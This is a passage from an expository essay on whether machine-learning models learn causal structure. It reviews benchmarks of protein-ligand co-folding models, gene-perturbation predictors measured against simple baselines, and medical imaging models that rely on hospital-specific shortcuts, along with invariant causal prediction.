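Docking had an advantage because earlier researchers had used it to choose the molecules. But for two of the three proteins, AlphaFold 3's confidence was close to chance at indicating whether a molecule binds, so it is not a reliable sign of binding. The mutation tests therefore show that a predicted pose does not amount to a prediction that the ligand binds. They are weaker evidence about whether the models have learned what determines a ligand's position when it does bind.

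### Mutations with measured effects

Unlike the earlier models, Boltz-2 also predicts how tightly a ligand binds. *Boltz-2* (2025) presents this as the model's key distinctive feature. Researchers can compare these predictions with measurements of how real mutations, such as those that make tumours resistant to a drug, affect binding.

Suenaga and Okimoto (2026), in *Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns across conformational states*, compared Boltz-2's predictions with the measured effects of mutations in kinases, a group of proteins that many cancer drugs target. One mutation in the kinase ABL1 raises the dose of dasatinib needed to block the protein about 2,100-fold, and Boltz-2 predicted a 63-fold rise. Ponatinib remains effective against the same mutation, with the dose rising about 5-fold, and Boltz-2 predicted a 3-fold rise. Across all the mutations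 they tested, the predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.72. Boltz-2 usually predicted the direction of the change correctly but underestimated its size.

Most of these measurements had been public for years, in databases that Boltz-2's developers used for training. Suenaga and Okimoto could not determine whether the training set included the measurements. The model may have learned how such mutations weaken binding or memorized the published results for these well-known ones.

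Bret and colleagues found much less sensitivity when they tested Boltz-2 on molecules from large drug searches. Its predictions of whether a molecule was active did not change with key mutations in the binding site, and sometimes did not change even when they swapped the protein for a different one. Both results would make sense if Boltz-2 had learned the effects of well-studied mutations but no general rule, though neither study establishes this. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 predictions of how mutations change a protein's shape with measured changes, and found limited accuracy, particularly for mutations with strong effects.

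Hasyim describes a more successful intervention. The protein p38α has two pockets that can hold the same molecule. When Boltz-2 was given the molecule alone, it placed it in the ATP pocket with 99.97% probability. When Hasyim added a drug that occupies the ATP pocket, Boltz-2 moved the molecule to the other pocket with 99.99% probability. Both predictions match experiments, but the answers were again familiar, because the experimental structures were in the training data.

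When researchers test protein structure models on a mutation with a known effect, that effect may have been in the training data. The effect of an invented mutation cannot have been, but no one has measured it, so there is no result to check the prediction against. Researchers can avoid both problems by measuring new cases after training has finished, as biologists can do when they switch off a gene and record what changes.

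### New complexes without mutations

Several teams have tested co-folding models on complexes published after the models' training cutoff. These tests do not alter the binding pocket, but the correct structures are known.

In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) collected 2,600 such complexes in a benchmark called Runs N' Poses. They scored each complex's similarity to the training data by multiplying the percentage of its pocket that matched a training pocket by the overlap between the two ligands' poses, so an 80% pocket match and a pose overlap of 0.5 would score 40. All four models they compared became less accurate as similarity fell. For 90 ligands in the least similar group (scores below 20), *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports success rates of 28.9% for AlphaFold 3, 27.8% for ESMFold2, 21.1%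 for Protenix and 15.6% for OpenDDE.

When Škrinjar and colleagues gave a docking program the protein's true shape, it did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the unfamiliar complexes were not inherently harder. They also tried copying the ligand's position from the most similar training complex and adjusting it to fit. For familiar complexes, this placed the ligand almost as accurately as AlphaFold 3 did, although the training complex was chosen by its similarity to the right answer. Boltz-2 was trained on more than 25,000 more structures than Boltz-1 but did no better at a given level of similarity. Most complexes in the benchmark on which AlphaFold 3 scored about 81% are familiar, with 87% having similarity scores above 50.

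Kim and colleagues report more favourable results. They tested the models on structures they had determined but not published, which showed hundreds of molecules bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. Of the 489 complexes clear enough to use, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each predicted about 70% correctly, Boltz-2 predicted 53%, and docking predicted 40%. AlphaFold 3's errors had no meaningful relation to how closely a ligand resembled those in its training data.

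The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Every Mac1 test used the same pocket, and up to 326 earlier structures of Mac1 with other ligands were public before the models' training data ended. The new ligands fell into only four main groups and tended to make the same contacts with the protein, so the models were tested on new ligands but a familiar protein and many familiar contacts. *MIRAGE* (2026) similarly found that the accuracy of binding strength predictions depended on how familiar the protein's family was, not the ligand.

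Accuracy does not always rise with similarity to the training data, however. In *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Boltz-1 on 253 complexes of receptors from families missing from its training data. The model's top prediction was within 2.5 Å of the true pose in 37% of cases, with no clear trend by similarity. It often placed ligands that bind elsewhere on the receptor in the usual pocket, much as the models in the mutation tests kept ATP in its usual place. Its confidence was consistently low in these cases, so the score can help identify a misplaced ligand even if it can't be used to tell whether a molecule binds. Physics-based docking corrected 45 of 84 wrong poses that were near the right site. Most of the team works for Schrödinger, which sells the docking software.

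The Mac1 structures also include a natural version of the mutation test, because some ligands change the shape of the pocket. In 20 of the complexes, a loop of the protein had moved by about 8 Å, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these movements. In 19 others, part of the backbone had flipped, and AlphaFold 3 predicted four of these flips. In a real complex, the ligand and the pocket shape each other, but AlphaFold 3 often placed the ligand correctly while getting the pocket around it wrong. Kim and colleagues take this as support for the idea that the models learn specific patterns of contact rather than the underlying physics.

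## Predicting the effect of switching genes on or off

When researchers mutated a binding site in a protein model's input, they had no laboratory result to compare the prediction with. Predictions about genes are easier to check, because a laboratory can switch a gene on or off in living cells and then measure the activity of all the others.

A gene is active when the cell copies it into RNA, usually as a step towards making a protein. Some proteins raise or lower the activity of other genes, so changing one gene can affect many.

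### Changing a different gene in each cell

Laboratories change genes with CRISPR, in which a short *guide* molecule leads a protein to a chosen gene. Depending on the protein, the gene becomes more active, becomes less active or stops working. A method called Perturb-seq does this for many genes at once:

1. Researchers add guides for many genes to a large population of cells, so that different cells receive different guides.
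2. Some days later, they measure the RNA in each cell and identify the guide it received.
3. They average the cells that received the same guide and compare them with *control cells*, whose guides target no gene.

Which guide a cell receives is largely random, so the guide works like the coin that sets the barometer's needle. The averaging is necessary because the method misses most of a cell's RNA. Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) note in *Diversity by Design* that more than 90% of the counts in such data are typically zero.

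Humans have roughly 20,000 genes that code for proteins, which makes about 200 million pairs, far too many to test. Predicting the effect of an untested pair requires knowing how the two genes' effects combine. Suppose that activating either gene A or gene B raises the activity of gene C. If A and B act by separate routes, activating both may raise C further. If both act through the same intermediate gene, and A alone pushes that gene to its limit, activating B as well will not raise C further. The effects of A and B alone on C look the same in both cases, but a causal model that included the intermediate gene would distinguish the two cases.

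### Adding two effects together

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep learning models on such pairs. Five of them (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) are *foundation models*, which learn from the RNA of millions of mostly undisturbed cells before any training for a particular task. The other two, GEARS and CPA, were designed to predict the effects of interventions on cells. scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not designed for this task, so the researchers added a simple linear step to convert their output into gene activity.

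The data came from an experiment that activated 100 genes individually, and 124 pairs of them, in the K562 line of leukaemia cells. The researchers trained the models on all the single activations and half of the pairs, then had them predict the effects of activating the other 62. They repeated this five times with different random halves.

They compared the models with two baselines that require no training. The *no-change* baseline predicts that every gene stays as active as in control cells. The *additive* baseline adds the two single effects:

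prediction for A and B together = level with A + level with B − level in control cells

For example, suppose the activity of gene C is 3 in control cells, 4 when A is active and 5 when B is active, on a scale where each extra unit means a doubling. The additive baseline predicts

4 + 5 − 3 = 6

A doubles C's activity and B quadruples it, so the additive baseline predicts eight times the normal level for both together, which is 6 on the log2 scale. If the laboratory measures 5.5 on that scale, the additive baseline is off by 0.5, and the no-change baseline, which predicts the normal level of 3, is off by 2.5.

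Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues combined such errors over the 1,000 most active genes. All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline, and the overall result was the same with other scores and other selections of genes. To check that they had used the models correctly, they asked the original developers to review the code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made CPA's results worse, so the paper reports the results without it.

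The additive baseline contains real knowledge of interventions because it uses the results of two experiments. But it only adds those results together, and has no information about which genes act through which others. If a model cannot beat this baseline, its performance is no evidence that it contains more causal information than the baseline does.

### Pairs whose joint effect is not a sum

The additive baseline is wrong whenever two genes interact, so this is where a deep model could show an advantage. Among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035, or 4%, where the result differed from the sum by more than chance would explain. When the two single effects went in the same direction, they sorted the results into three classes. For gene C in the example, they would be:

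- *Buffering*: C ends up between 3 and 6, so the joint effect is smaller than the sum. This happened in 2.3% of all combinations.
- *Synergistic*: C ends up above 6 (0.6%).
- *Opposite*: C falls below 3, although A and B each raise it. This never happened.

They counted a model as predicting an interaction when its prediction differed from the sum by more than a threshold, and checked how many of these predictions were right at different thresholds. No model did better than the no-change baseline.

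That baseline contains no information about interactions. Its predictions differ most from the sum of the single effects when those effects are large, which is also when there is the most room for buffering. A model can therefore identify some buffering just by predicting changes that are too small. The deep models also mostly predicted buffering. They rarely predicted synergy, and those predictions were even more rarely correct.

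For most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT also predicted the same activity whichever genes the laboratory had activated, and the predictions of GEARS and scFoundation varied much less than the measurements. The same two haemoglobin genes were repeatedly among the strongest predicted interactions, because most of the models predicted almost no change in them even though activating single genes had large effects on them.

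### Genes that nobody has switched off

A harder task is to predict the effect of switching off a gene that was never switched off in the training data. Since there are no single effects to add, the simplest baseline predicts the same result for every gene: the average over all the interventions in the training data. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that none of the deep models they tested on this task consistently beat this baseline. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) and *Systema* (Viñas Torné and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple baselines matched or beat leading models.

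Earlier reports of success had compared the models with methods that were easier to beat. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which introduced that model, compared its single-gene predictions with CPA, a no-change baseline and a method that passes effects along an estimated network of genes. According to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, CPA was not designed for unseen genes, and the linear model in scGPT's own tests seems to have predicted no change for any unseen gene.

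A linear model consistently made the best predictions. It described each switched-off gene with ten numbers taken from an earlier Perturb-seq experiment, usually in a different type of cell. Descriptions of genes that scGPT and scFoundation had learned from undisturbed cells helped much less. An earlier version of the paper, *Deep learning-based predictions of gene perturbation effects*, suggested that the foundation models do poorly partly because their original training data are observational.

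This is plausible, since records of undisturbed cells, like barometer records, fit more than one causal model. The usual method of prediction adds to the problem. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, describes it as setting a gene's activity to zero in the network's input and reading off the predicted activity of the other genes. But a network trained on undisturbed cells has learned what cells look like when that gene happens to be inactive, rather than what happens when someone switches it off.

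The linear model's ten numbers for each gene summarise what happened when someone switched off *the same gene* in other cells. The model was therefore adapting a known result, so its success is weaker support for learning from interventions than it seems. It does not show that this approach helps with genes that nobody has switched off in any cells.

Each simple baseline excludes a different cheap explanation for a good score:

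| Baseline | Information it uses | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Control cells | The model predicts some effect of intervening |
| Average of all interventions | Past interventions, ignoring which gene changed | It predicts something specific to the gene |
| Sum of single effects | One experiment on each gene in the pair | It predicts something about how effects combine |
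| Result from another cell type | The same intervention elsewhere | It predicts how this cell type differs |

*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses the average in this way. However, shrinking every sum slightly might beat even the additive baseline without any information about particular genes, because buffering was almost four times as common as synergy in the K562 data.

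### Whether the scores hide real differences

Mejia and colleagues argue that the average does well because common scores reward it. One reason is that an intervention usually changes few genes. Suppose it changes 10 genes out of 1,000 by one unit each. The average misses all ten changes, for a total squared error of 10. A network that predicts all ten correctly but is off by 0.15 on each of the other 990 genes has a total squared error of about 22, more than twice as high.

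Comparing against control cells causes another problem, because cells that have received any intervention may differ from controls in the same general way. A popular score, the Pearson delta, measures the correlation between predicted and actual changes from the control cells. If the shared change is large, predicting the average change for every gene scores well without using any information about the particular gene.

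Mejia and colleagues therefore measure changes from the average treated cell and give more weight to genes that respond unusually strongly to the intervention. They also estimate the best score a model could realistically achieve by splitting the cells that received the same intervention in half and using one half to predict the other. On these scores, predicting the average treated cell drops to the bottom of the scale. Retraining GEARS to minimise the weighted error also made its predictions more varied and more accurate.

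Miller and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 14 data sets and 13 scores in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. They first checked whether each score distinguished a nearly ideal prediction from an uninformative one. On the scores that did, deep models beat the no-change, average and linear baselines, but beat the additive baseline only in some cases.

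Weighted scores have their own weakness, because the measured result determines how much each gene counts. In the example, suppose each of the ten changed genes counts 100 times as much as any other. The average then has an error of 1,000. A network that gets the ten right but wrongly predicts one-unit changes in 200 other genes has an error of only 200, so it scores much better than the average. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, object similarly to scoring only the genes that change most, because this leaves out every gene that should have stayed the same. They consider the search for non-additive effects relevant and easy to interpret, though it works only for pairs.

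The reply rebuts the claim that deep models have learned nothing specific to each gene. It is much weaker evidence that the models have learned how genes work together, because the additive baseline remains hard to beat even on the scores that the reply's defenders prefer.

### Predicting responses in unfamiliar cells

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, has run a public competition since 2025. The first Virtual Cell Challenge asked teams to predict the effects of turning down genes in human embryonic stem cells, and gave them some results from the same cells as training data. More than 1,200 teams took part. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost all the models did worse than the baseline on average error, one of the three scores. The rules did not penalise this, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two scores, one of which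 they could raise by exaggerating the predicted changes. The winners combined a neural network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes a 15th-placed entry based on a model from 1970.

The 2026 competition was closer to a test of causal knowledge. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams received only undisturbed cells from each new cell line and a list of genes to turn down. If gene A raises C through an intermediate gene that cannot work in the new cells, a good causal model should predict that A will have no effect on C there.

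Teams could still use results from other cells, which covered nearly all of the 300 genes in the final test. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the top five teams started from such results and adjusted them for the new cells. The sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.44, using a large collection of its own experiments. Two independent researchers came second with 0.33, using public data and no foundation model. The drug company Xaira's team came third. It had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but combined the model's output with earlier experiments and corrected the result statistically.

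Arc's analysis found that the leading models did not adapt these results enough. When a laboratory turned down the same gene in different cell lines, the measured responses had a similarity of 0.55, but the ten best models in the validation round predicted responses with similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. They also predicted far too many changes. A typical intervention in that round significantly changed between 22 and 44 genes, while Illumina's model typically predicted about 500. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said the models did not yet add much to a real measurement from another cell line.

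Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (1 December 2026) report a more encouraging result in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*. They trained a language model, CellGemma, on 564 million cell profiles, with further training on 15,905 different interventions. CellGemma predicts how a response differs from the average one, so it cannot score well by repeating the average. Across 32 tests on unfamiliar drugs, genes, cells and patients, it recovered 49% of the signal that could be recovered given the noise in the data. Always predicting the average recovered 33%, and the best earlier model with similarly broad coverage recovered 31%.

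The researchers also used CellGemma to choose new experiments. They wanted to increase the amount of a protein called GPNMB on thyroid cancer cells so that engineered immune cells could recognise and kill the cancer cells. CellGemma screened 15,000 compounds, and laboratory tests of compounds absent from its training data found some that raised GPNMB and made the immune cells more effective, though the effects varied between cell lines. The model made these predictions before the measurements, so it cannot have memorised the answers. The results are stronger evidence of causal knowledge if few of its other choices failed and if a simpler method would rarely have found compounds that work.

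### Why a model might fail

A model that does no better than predicting the average may have learned little about interventions because it was trained mostly on undisturbed cells. Its training data may also have included too few interventions, or the score may be too coarse to show what it has learned. Several of these explanations can be true at once.

The score is the easiest to check. Researchers can score a repeat of the same experiment as if it were a prediction. If the repeat hardly beats the average, a model's failure to beat the average is only weak evidence against the model. CellGemma's percentages already allow for noise and still leave half of the achievable signal unexplained, so an insensitive score can't be the only reason for the remaining errors. It also can't explain why the models in the 2026 competition predicted such similar responses in different cells.

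Researchers could test whether the kind of data matters by training two copies of one network on equal numbers of cells, one copy on undisturbed cells and the other on cells with altered genes. They would then test both copies on genes not altered in any training cell, which would avoid the overlap that helped the linear model. If the copy trained on altered cells predicted clearly better, that would support the view that undisturbed cells lack the necessary information.

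If the problem is the amount of data, accuracy should keep rising as the number of interventions grows. The models trained on only 62 of the 4,950 possible pairs of the 100 genes in the K562 experiment. If accuracy stopped rising well below the level of a repeated experiment, more data of the same kind would not be enough. The network's design might be at fault, or RNA measurements might miss something important, such as the amounts of proteins in the cell. Simulated cells with known connections between genes could help to tell these explanations apart, because researchers could generate as much data as they liked and measure everything.

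A better score would still not show that a model has learned which genes act through which others. A more direct test would use pairs like A and B, whose separate effects on C are the same whether or not they act through the same route. The additive baseline makes the same prediction in both cases, so only a model with more information could consistently predict which pairs will raise C more together than either gene does alone.

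## Medical models moved to new hospitals and new treatment policies

Doctors can't withhold treatment from patients to check a prediction the way biologists can switch off a gene, so medical models learn mostly from records of patients whom doctors were already treating. A model may accurately predict what happens to these patients and still be wrong about what would happen if doctors treated them differently.

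### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

In the mid-1990s, a large US project tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The models predicted each patient's risk of death, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). On one data set their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

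The researchers still judged the neural networks too risky to use. Another method in the project, which produced readable rules, had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were *less* likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which brought their risk below average. Caruana (2017) points out in *Transparent ML* that asthma patients also tend to seek help sooner.

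Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die under current practice, and that 25% would die if doctors treated them at home. Then

P(death | asthma) = 0.05

P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)) = 0.25

A model that predicts a 5% risk of death for asthma patients is accurate for the patients in the records, and would also be accurate on held-out data. But if a hospital used this prediction to decide to send asthma patients home, those patients would lose the care that had kept their risk low, and a quarter of them would die.

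Asthma affects survival in two ways, by making pneumonia more dangerous and by prompting doctors to treat the patient intensively. Under current practice the second effect outweighs the first, but sending patients with asthma home would remove the intensive treatment and leave the added danger. A causal model that included treatment could predict this, but the 46 facts recorded about each patient did not include treatment.

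Caruana and colleagues returned to the project's data on 14,199 patients with a newer kind of model, which draws a separate graph of how each factor affects predicted risk. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843), but it also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. An expert can correct such a model by deleting or redrawing the asthma graph, but this takes medical knowledge that the records don't contain. Retraining the model without the asthma column might not be enough, since it could rely on wheezing, which is also in the records, instead. The neural networks of the 1990s were harder to repair because nobody could see what similar patterns they had learned.

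Whether a model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022) notes in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under current care. London's defence of reliable regularities in medicine therefore holds for the insurer, but not for a doctor deciding whom to send home.

### Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

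A model can also perform worse when it moves to another hospital, even if nobody changes how patients are treated. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The table gives the networks' AUC on X-rays they had not trained on.

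| Source of training X-rays | Tested on the same source | Tested on the other large source | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The AUC of 0.931 on the combined set of X-rays is misleading. When Zech and colleagues tested the same network on each source separately, its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays and 0.733 on NIH's. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1% of NIH's, so a network could do well on the combined set by recognising the hospital. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

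A network trained to recognise the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. Technicians place a metal marker on the patient to show left and right, and its style differs between hospitals, but the network could identify the hospital without it, from most individual regions of an image. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency department X-rays from its ward X-rays without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

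To test whether the pneumonia networks used this information, Zech and colleagues built training sets with equal numbers of patients from NIH and Mount Sinai, and varied only how common pneumonia was at each. When 5% of patients at both hospitals had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When 9.9% had it at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on new X-rays from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. The network relied more on which hospital an X-ray came from when that was a better predictor of pneumonia.

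Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the scores there are uncertain. The network trained on both sources also had the highest score of the three there, even though its score dropped the most. A large drop shows that the original score was inflated, but not that the network is worse than the others.

### Swapping the markers on COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020, many teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. Often all their COVID-19 images came from one collection and all the rest from another, so a network could identify the disease from any difference between the collections. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach with 408 COVID-19 images, taken mostly from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 X-rays from NIH. They also built a second data set with both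 kinds of image from the same region of Spain.

Networks trained on the first data set had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same collections and 0.76 on the Spanish images. DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish data to contain fewer shortcuts, but networks trained on them did no better. Their AUC was 0.995 on new Spanish images and 0.70 on the first data set.

The gap remained when the researchers counted only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Without this restriction, different definitions of the disease in the two data sets might have explained the gap, because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and an infected patient's lungs may look normal.

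To find the shortcuts, the researchers first made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the left-right markers and the edges of the image. The researchers then trained other networks to redraw healthy X-rays to look like COVID-19 ones, and vice versa. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed markers.

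Finally, the researchers intervened on the images by swapping the markers between a COVID-19 X-ray and a healthy one. In their published example, the healthy patient's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost 50%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four of these swaps changed the prediction as much. For the patient with COVID-19, the probability fell only from over 99.9% to about 99%, so the network must also have relied on other features. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 collection, also raised the predicted probability.

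### Medical models in 2025 and 2026

Newer tests give mixed results. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For one of the networks, the average AUC over eight conditions fell from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. Its average over ten conditions rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi, probably because five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

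The AUC measures only how well a network ranks patients. To decide who has a condition, a hospital also needs a cut-off score, and the cut-offs chosen at NIH transferred badly. The same network detected 42% of cases of fluid in the lungs at NIH but only one of 121 at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford patients well. A hospital might fix this by choosing a new cut-off from its own data. The failure would be serious for patients, but it is weak evidence about which image features the network uses.

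Chapagai and colleagues also found that saliency maps are poor at flagging individual errors. The maps' brightest point fell inside the abnormality at most 57.5% of the time, while radiologists asked to mark it succeeded 88.8% of the time. For one network, maps that concentrated on the chest tended to accompany correct predictions in Hanoi, but at NIH they accompanied wrong predictions slightly more often. DeGrave and colleagues' marker swaps are therefore much better evidence of a shortcut than the maps that suggested them.

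Large models trained on many kinds of medical image still encode where an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten models of tissue samples. In all but one, the samples that a model represented most similarly were more likely to share a medical centre than a type of cancer. Shin, Marshall and Komorowski (2025) compared two chest X-ray models in *Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets* and found that the slightly less accurate one was notably stable across data sets.

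Removing information about the hospital does not reliably help a network work at new hospitals. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), first training a network on unlabelled X-rays from several hospitals raised its AUC at a new one by about 0.095. Training it further to remove information about which hospital an image came from helped only under some shifts, perhaps because the network did not always rely on that information.

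### Relations that hold in every hospital

Differences between hospitals can also help researchers find causes. If two hospitals differ in many ways, but an outcome arises from its direct causes by the same process in both, then

P(outcome | direct causes, hospital A) = P(outcome | direct causes, hospital B)

Some relations may change from one hospital to the next. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced *invariant causal prediction*, a method that searches for the relations that stay the same.

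Suppose two hospitals record whether each patient has difficulty swallowing and whether staff took the X-ray with a portable scanner. Difficulty swallowing can cause pneumonia by letting food into the lungs, and it affects 50% of patients at Hospital A and 20% at Hospital B. Hospital A uses portable scanners for 80% of patients with pneumonia, who are often too ill to move, and for 20% of the others. Hospital B uses whichever scanner is free, which is a portable one for half of all patients.

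| Share of patients who have pneumonia | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 25% | 16% |
| Difficulty swallowing | 40% | 40% |
| No difficulty swallowing | 10% | 10% |
| Portable scanner | 57% | 16% |
| Fixed scanner | 8% | 16% |

The 57% comes from the share of hospital A's patients who have both pneumonia and a portable X-ray, divided by the share who have a portable X-ray:

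(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.57

The method tests every set of variables and keeps the sets that predict pneumonia in the same way at both hospitals. Swallowing alone passes, but the scanner alone fails. The two together also fail, because among patients with both difficulty swallowing and a portable X-ray, 73% have pneumonia at A but 40% do at B. Using no variables fails too, since the overall pneumonia rates differ. The method then reports the variables that appear in every set that passed, which here is only swallowing.

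With high probability, everything on this list is a direct cause, although the list may be incomplete. The method requires hospitals that differ in their patients or in how they use their scanners. If they did not differ, every set would pass, including the empty one, and the list would be empty. The process that produces the outcome must also be the same in both hospitals, and unrecorded causes can make a real cause look unstable.

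Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved that predicting from a stable set of variables is the best choice when an adversary may change the other relations in the most harmful way. The example shows why, and how much accuracy this protection can sacrifice. Suppose two predictors have learned hospital A's percentages, one from swallowing alone and the other from swallowing and the scanner. Both are then used at hospitals with the same kinds of patient but different scanner policies. The table gives their average squared error, so lower is better.

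| Use of portable scanners (pneumonia patients / others) | Swallowing only | Swallowing and scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20%, as at hospital A | 0.165 | 0.115 |
| 70% / 30% | 0.165 | 0.150 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.165 | 0.220 |
| 0% / 100% | 0.165 | 0.396 |

The predictor that uses only the cause has the same error everywhere. The other predictor is far worse if a hospital reverses the policy, but better if the policy changes only a little.

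### When using every feature works better

Real populations often differ only a little in this sense. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared the two approaches on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, income and voting. For each task, they trained models on one population and tested them on another. To predict income, for example, they trained on parts of the United States outside New England and tested on New England.

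The researchers called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. For diabetes, the causal features were education, past smoking, sex and marital status. A wider set, called arguably causal, added features such as obesity, which can be both a cause and a result of diabetes or its treatment. Neither set included high blood pressure, because it is a consequence of diabetes.

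In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate in both the old population and the new one, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly more between the two populations when models used only causal features than when they used all features. It fell less in only one task, where the causal model predicted the most common outcome for everyone. In the five tasks that included consequences of the outcome, adding these to the causes improved accuracy in the new population. Methods designed to find stable relations did no better, and invariant causal prediction identified any causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt tried it.

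Some of the gap exists because the causal sets contained so little information. For predicting deaths in hospital, the causal models used 5 features and the full models used 7,491. But even the wider set, which had 1,445 features in that task, did not beat the full set.

The main reason is that many non-causal signs remain predictive when the population changes. Diabetes raises the risk of high blood pressure in many groups of people, so high blood pressure remains a useful sign of diabetes. Diagnosis usually means inferring a disease from its effects. For example, cloudy patches on an X-ray are an effect of pneumonia, so a pneumonia detector restricted to causes would have to ignore them.

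Another reason is that the effect of a cause may vary. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching results much more in Tennessee than in California. A direct cause's relation to the outcome is stable only when all the other direct causes are taken into account, and real data rarely include them all.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, examining three of the tasks where causal features had done worst. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal, such as place of birth in the income task, had some of the least stable relations with the outcome, while the relations for many non-causal features hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that some features were misclassified or that important causes were missing, so the tasks did not meet the theory's assumptions. They also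 simulated data in which the non-causal relations reversed, and the causal predictor did better on those data.

This explains the result but doesn't overturn it. Nastl and Hardt already accepted the theory but questioned how often its assumptions hold. Someone choosing features for a real task faces the same difficulty, because they usually can't tell in advance which relations will change.

Causal knowledge may be more useful for deciding how to combine features than for choosing which ones to keep. *CAFE* (2026) describes a program that uses an approximate causal structure to combine features into new ones. On US census data, its models kept 91% to 95% of their performance when they moved from California to other states or from 2014 to 2018. In two of those three shifts, a rival program guided by correlations did worse than the original features alone. CAFE's advantage was clearest in artificial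 shifts, where its accuracy fell a quarter to a third as much as its rivals', but the researchers had designed those shifts to leave the causal process intact.

### What a change of hospital can reveal

A model that works at a new hospital may still depend on a shortcut that both hospitals share. According to Nastl and Hardt, the 1990s pneumonia project had data from 78 hospitals in 23 states, and those hospitals commonly sent asthma patients to intensive care. Testing the model at another hospital with the same practice would only have confirmed that asthma patients die less often.

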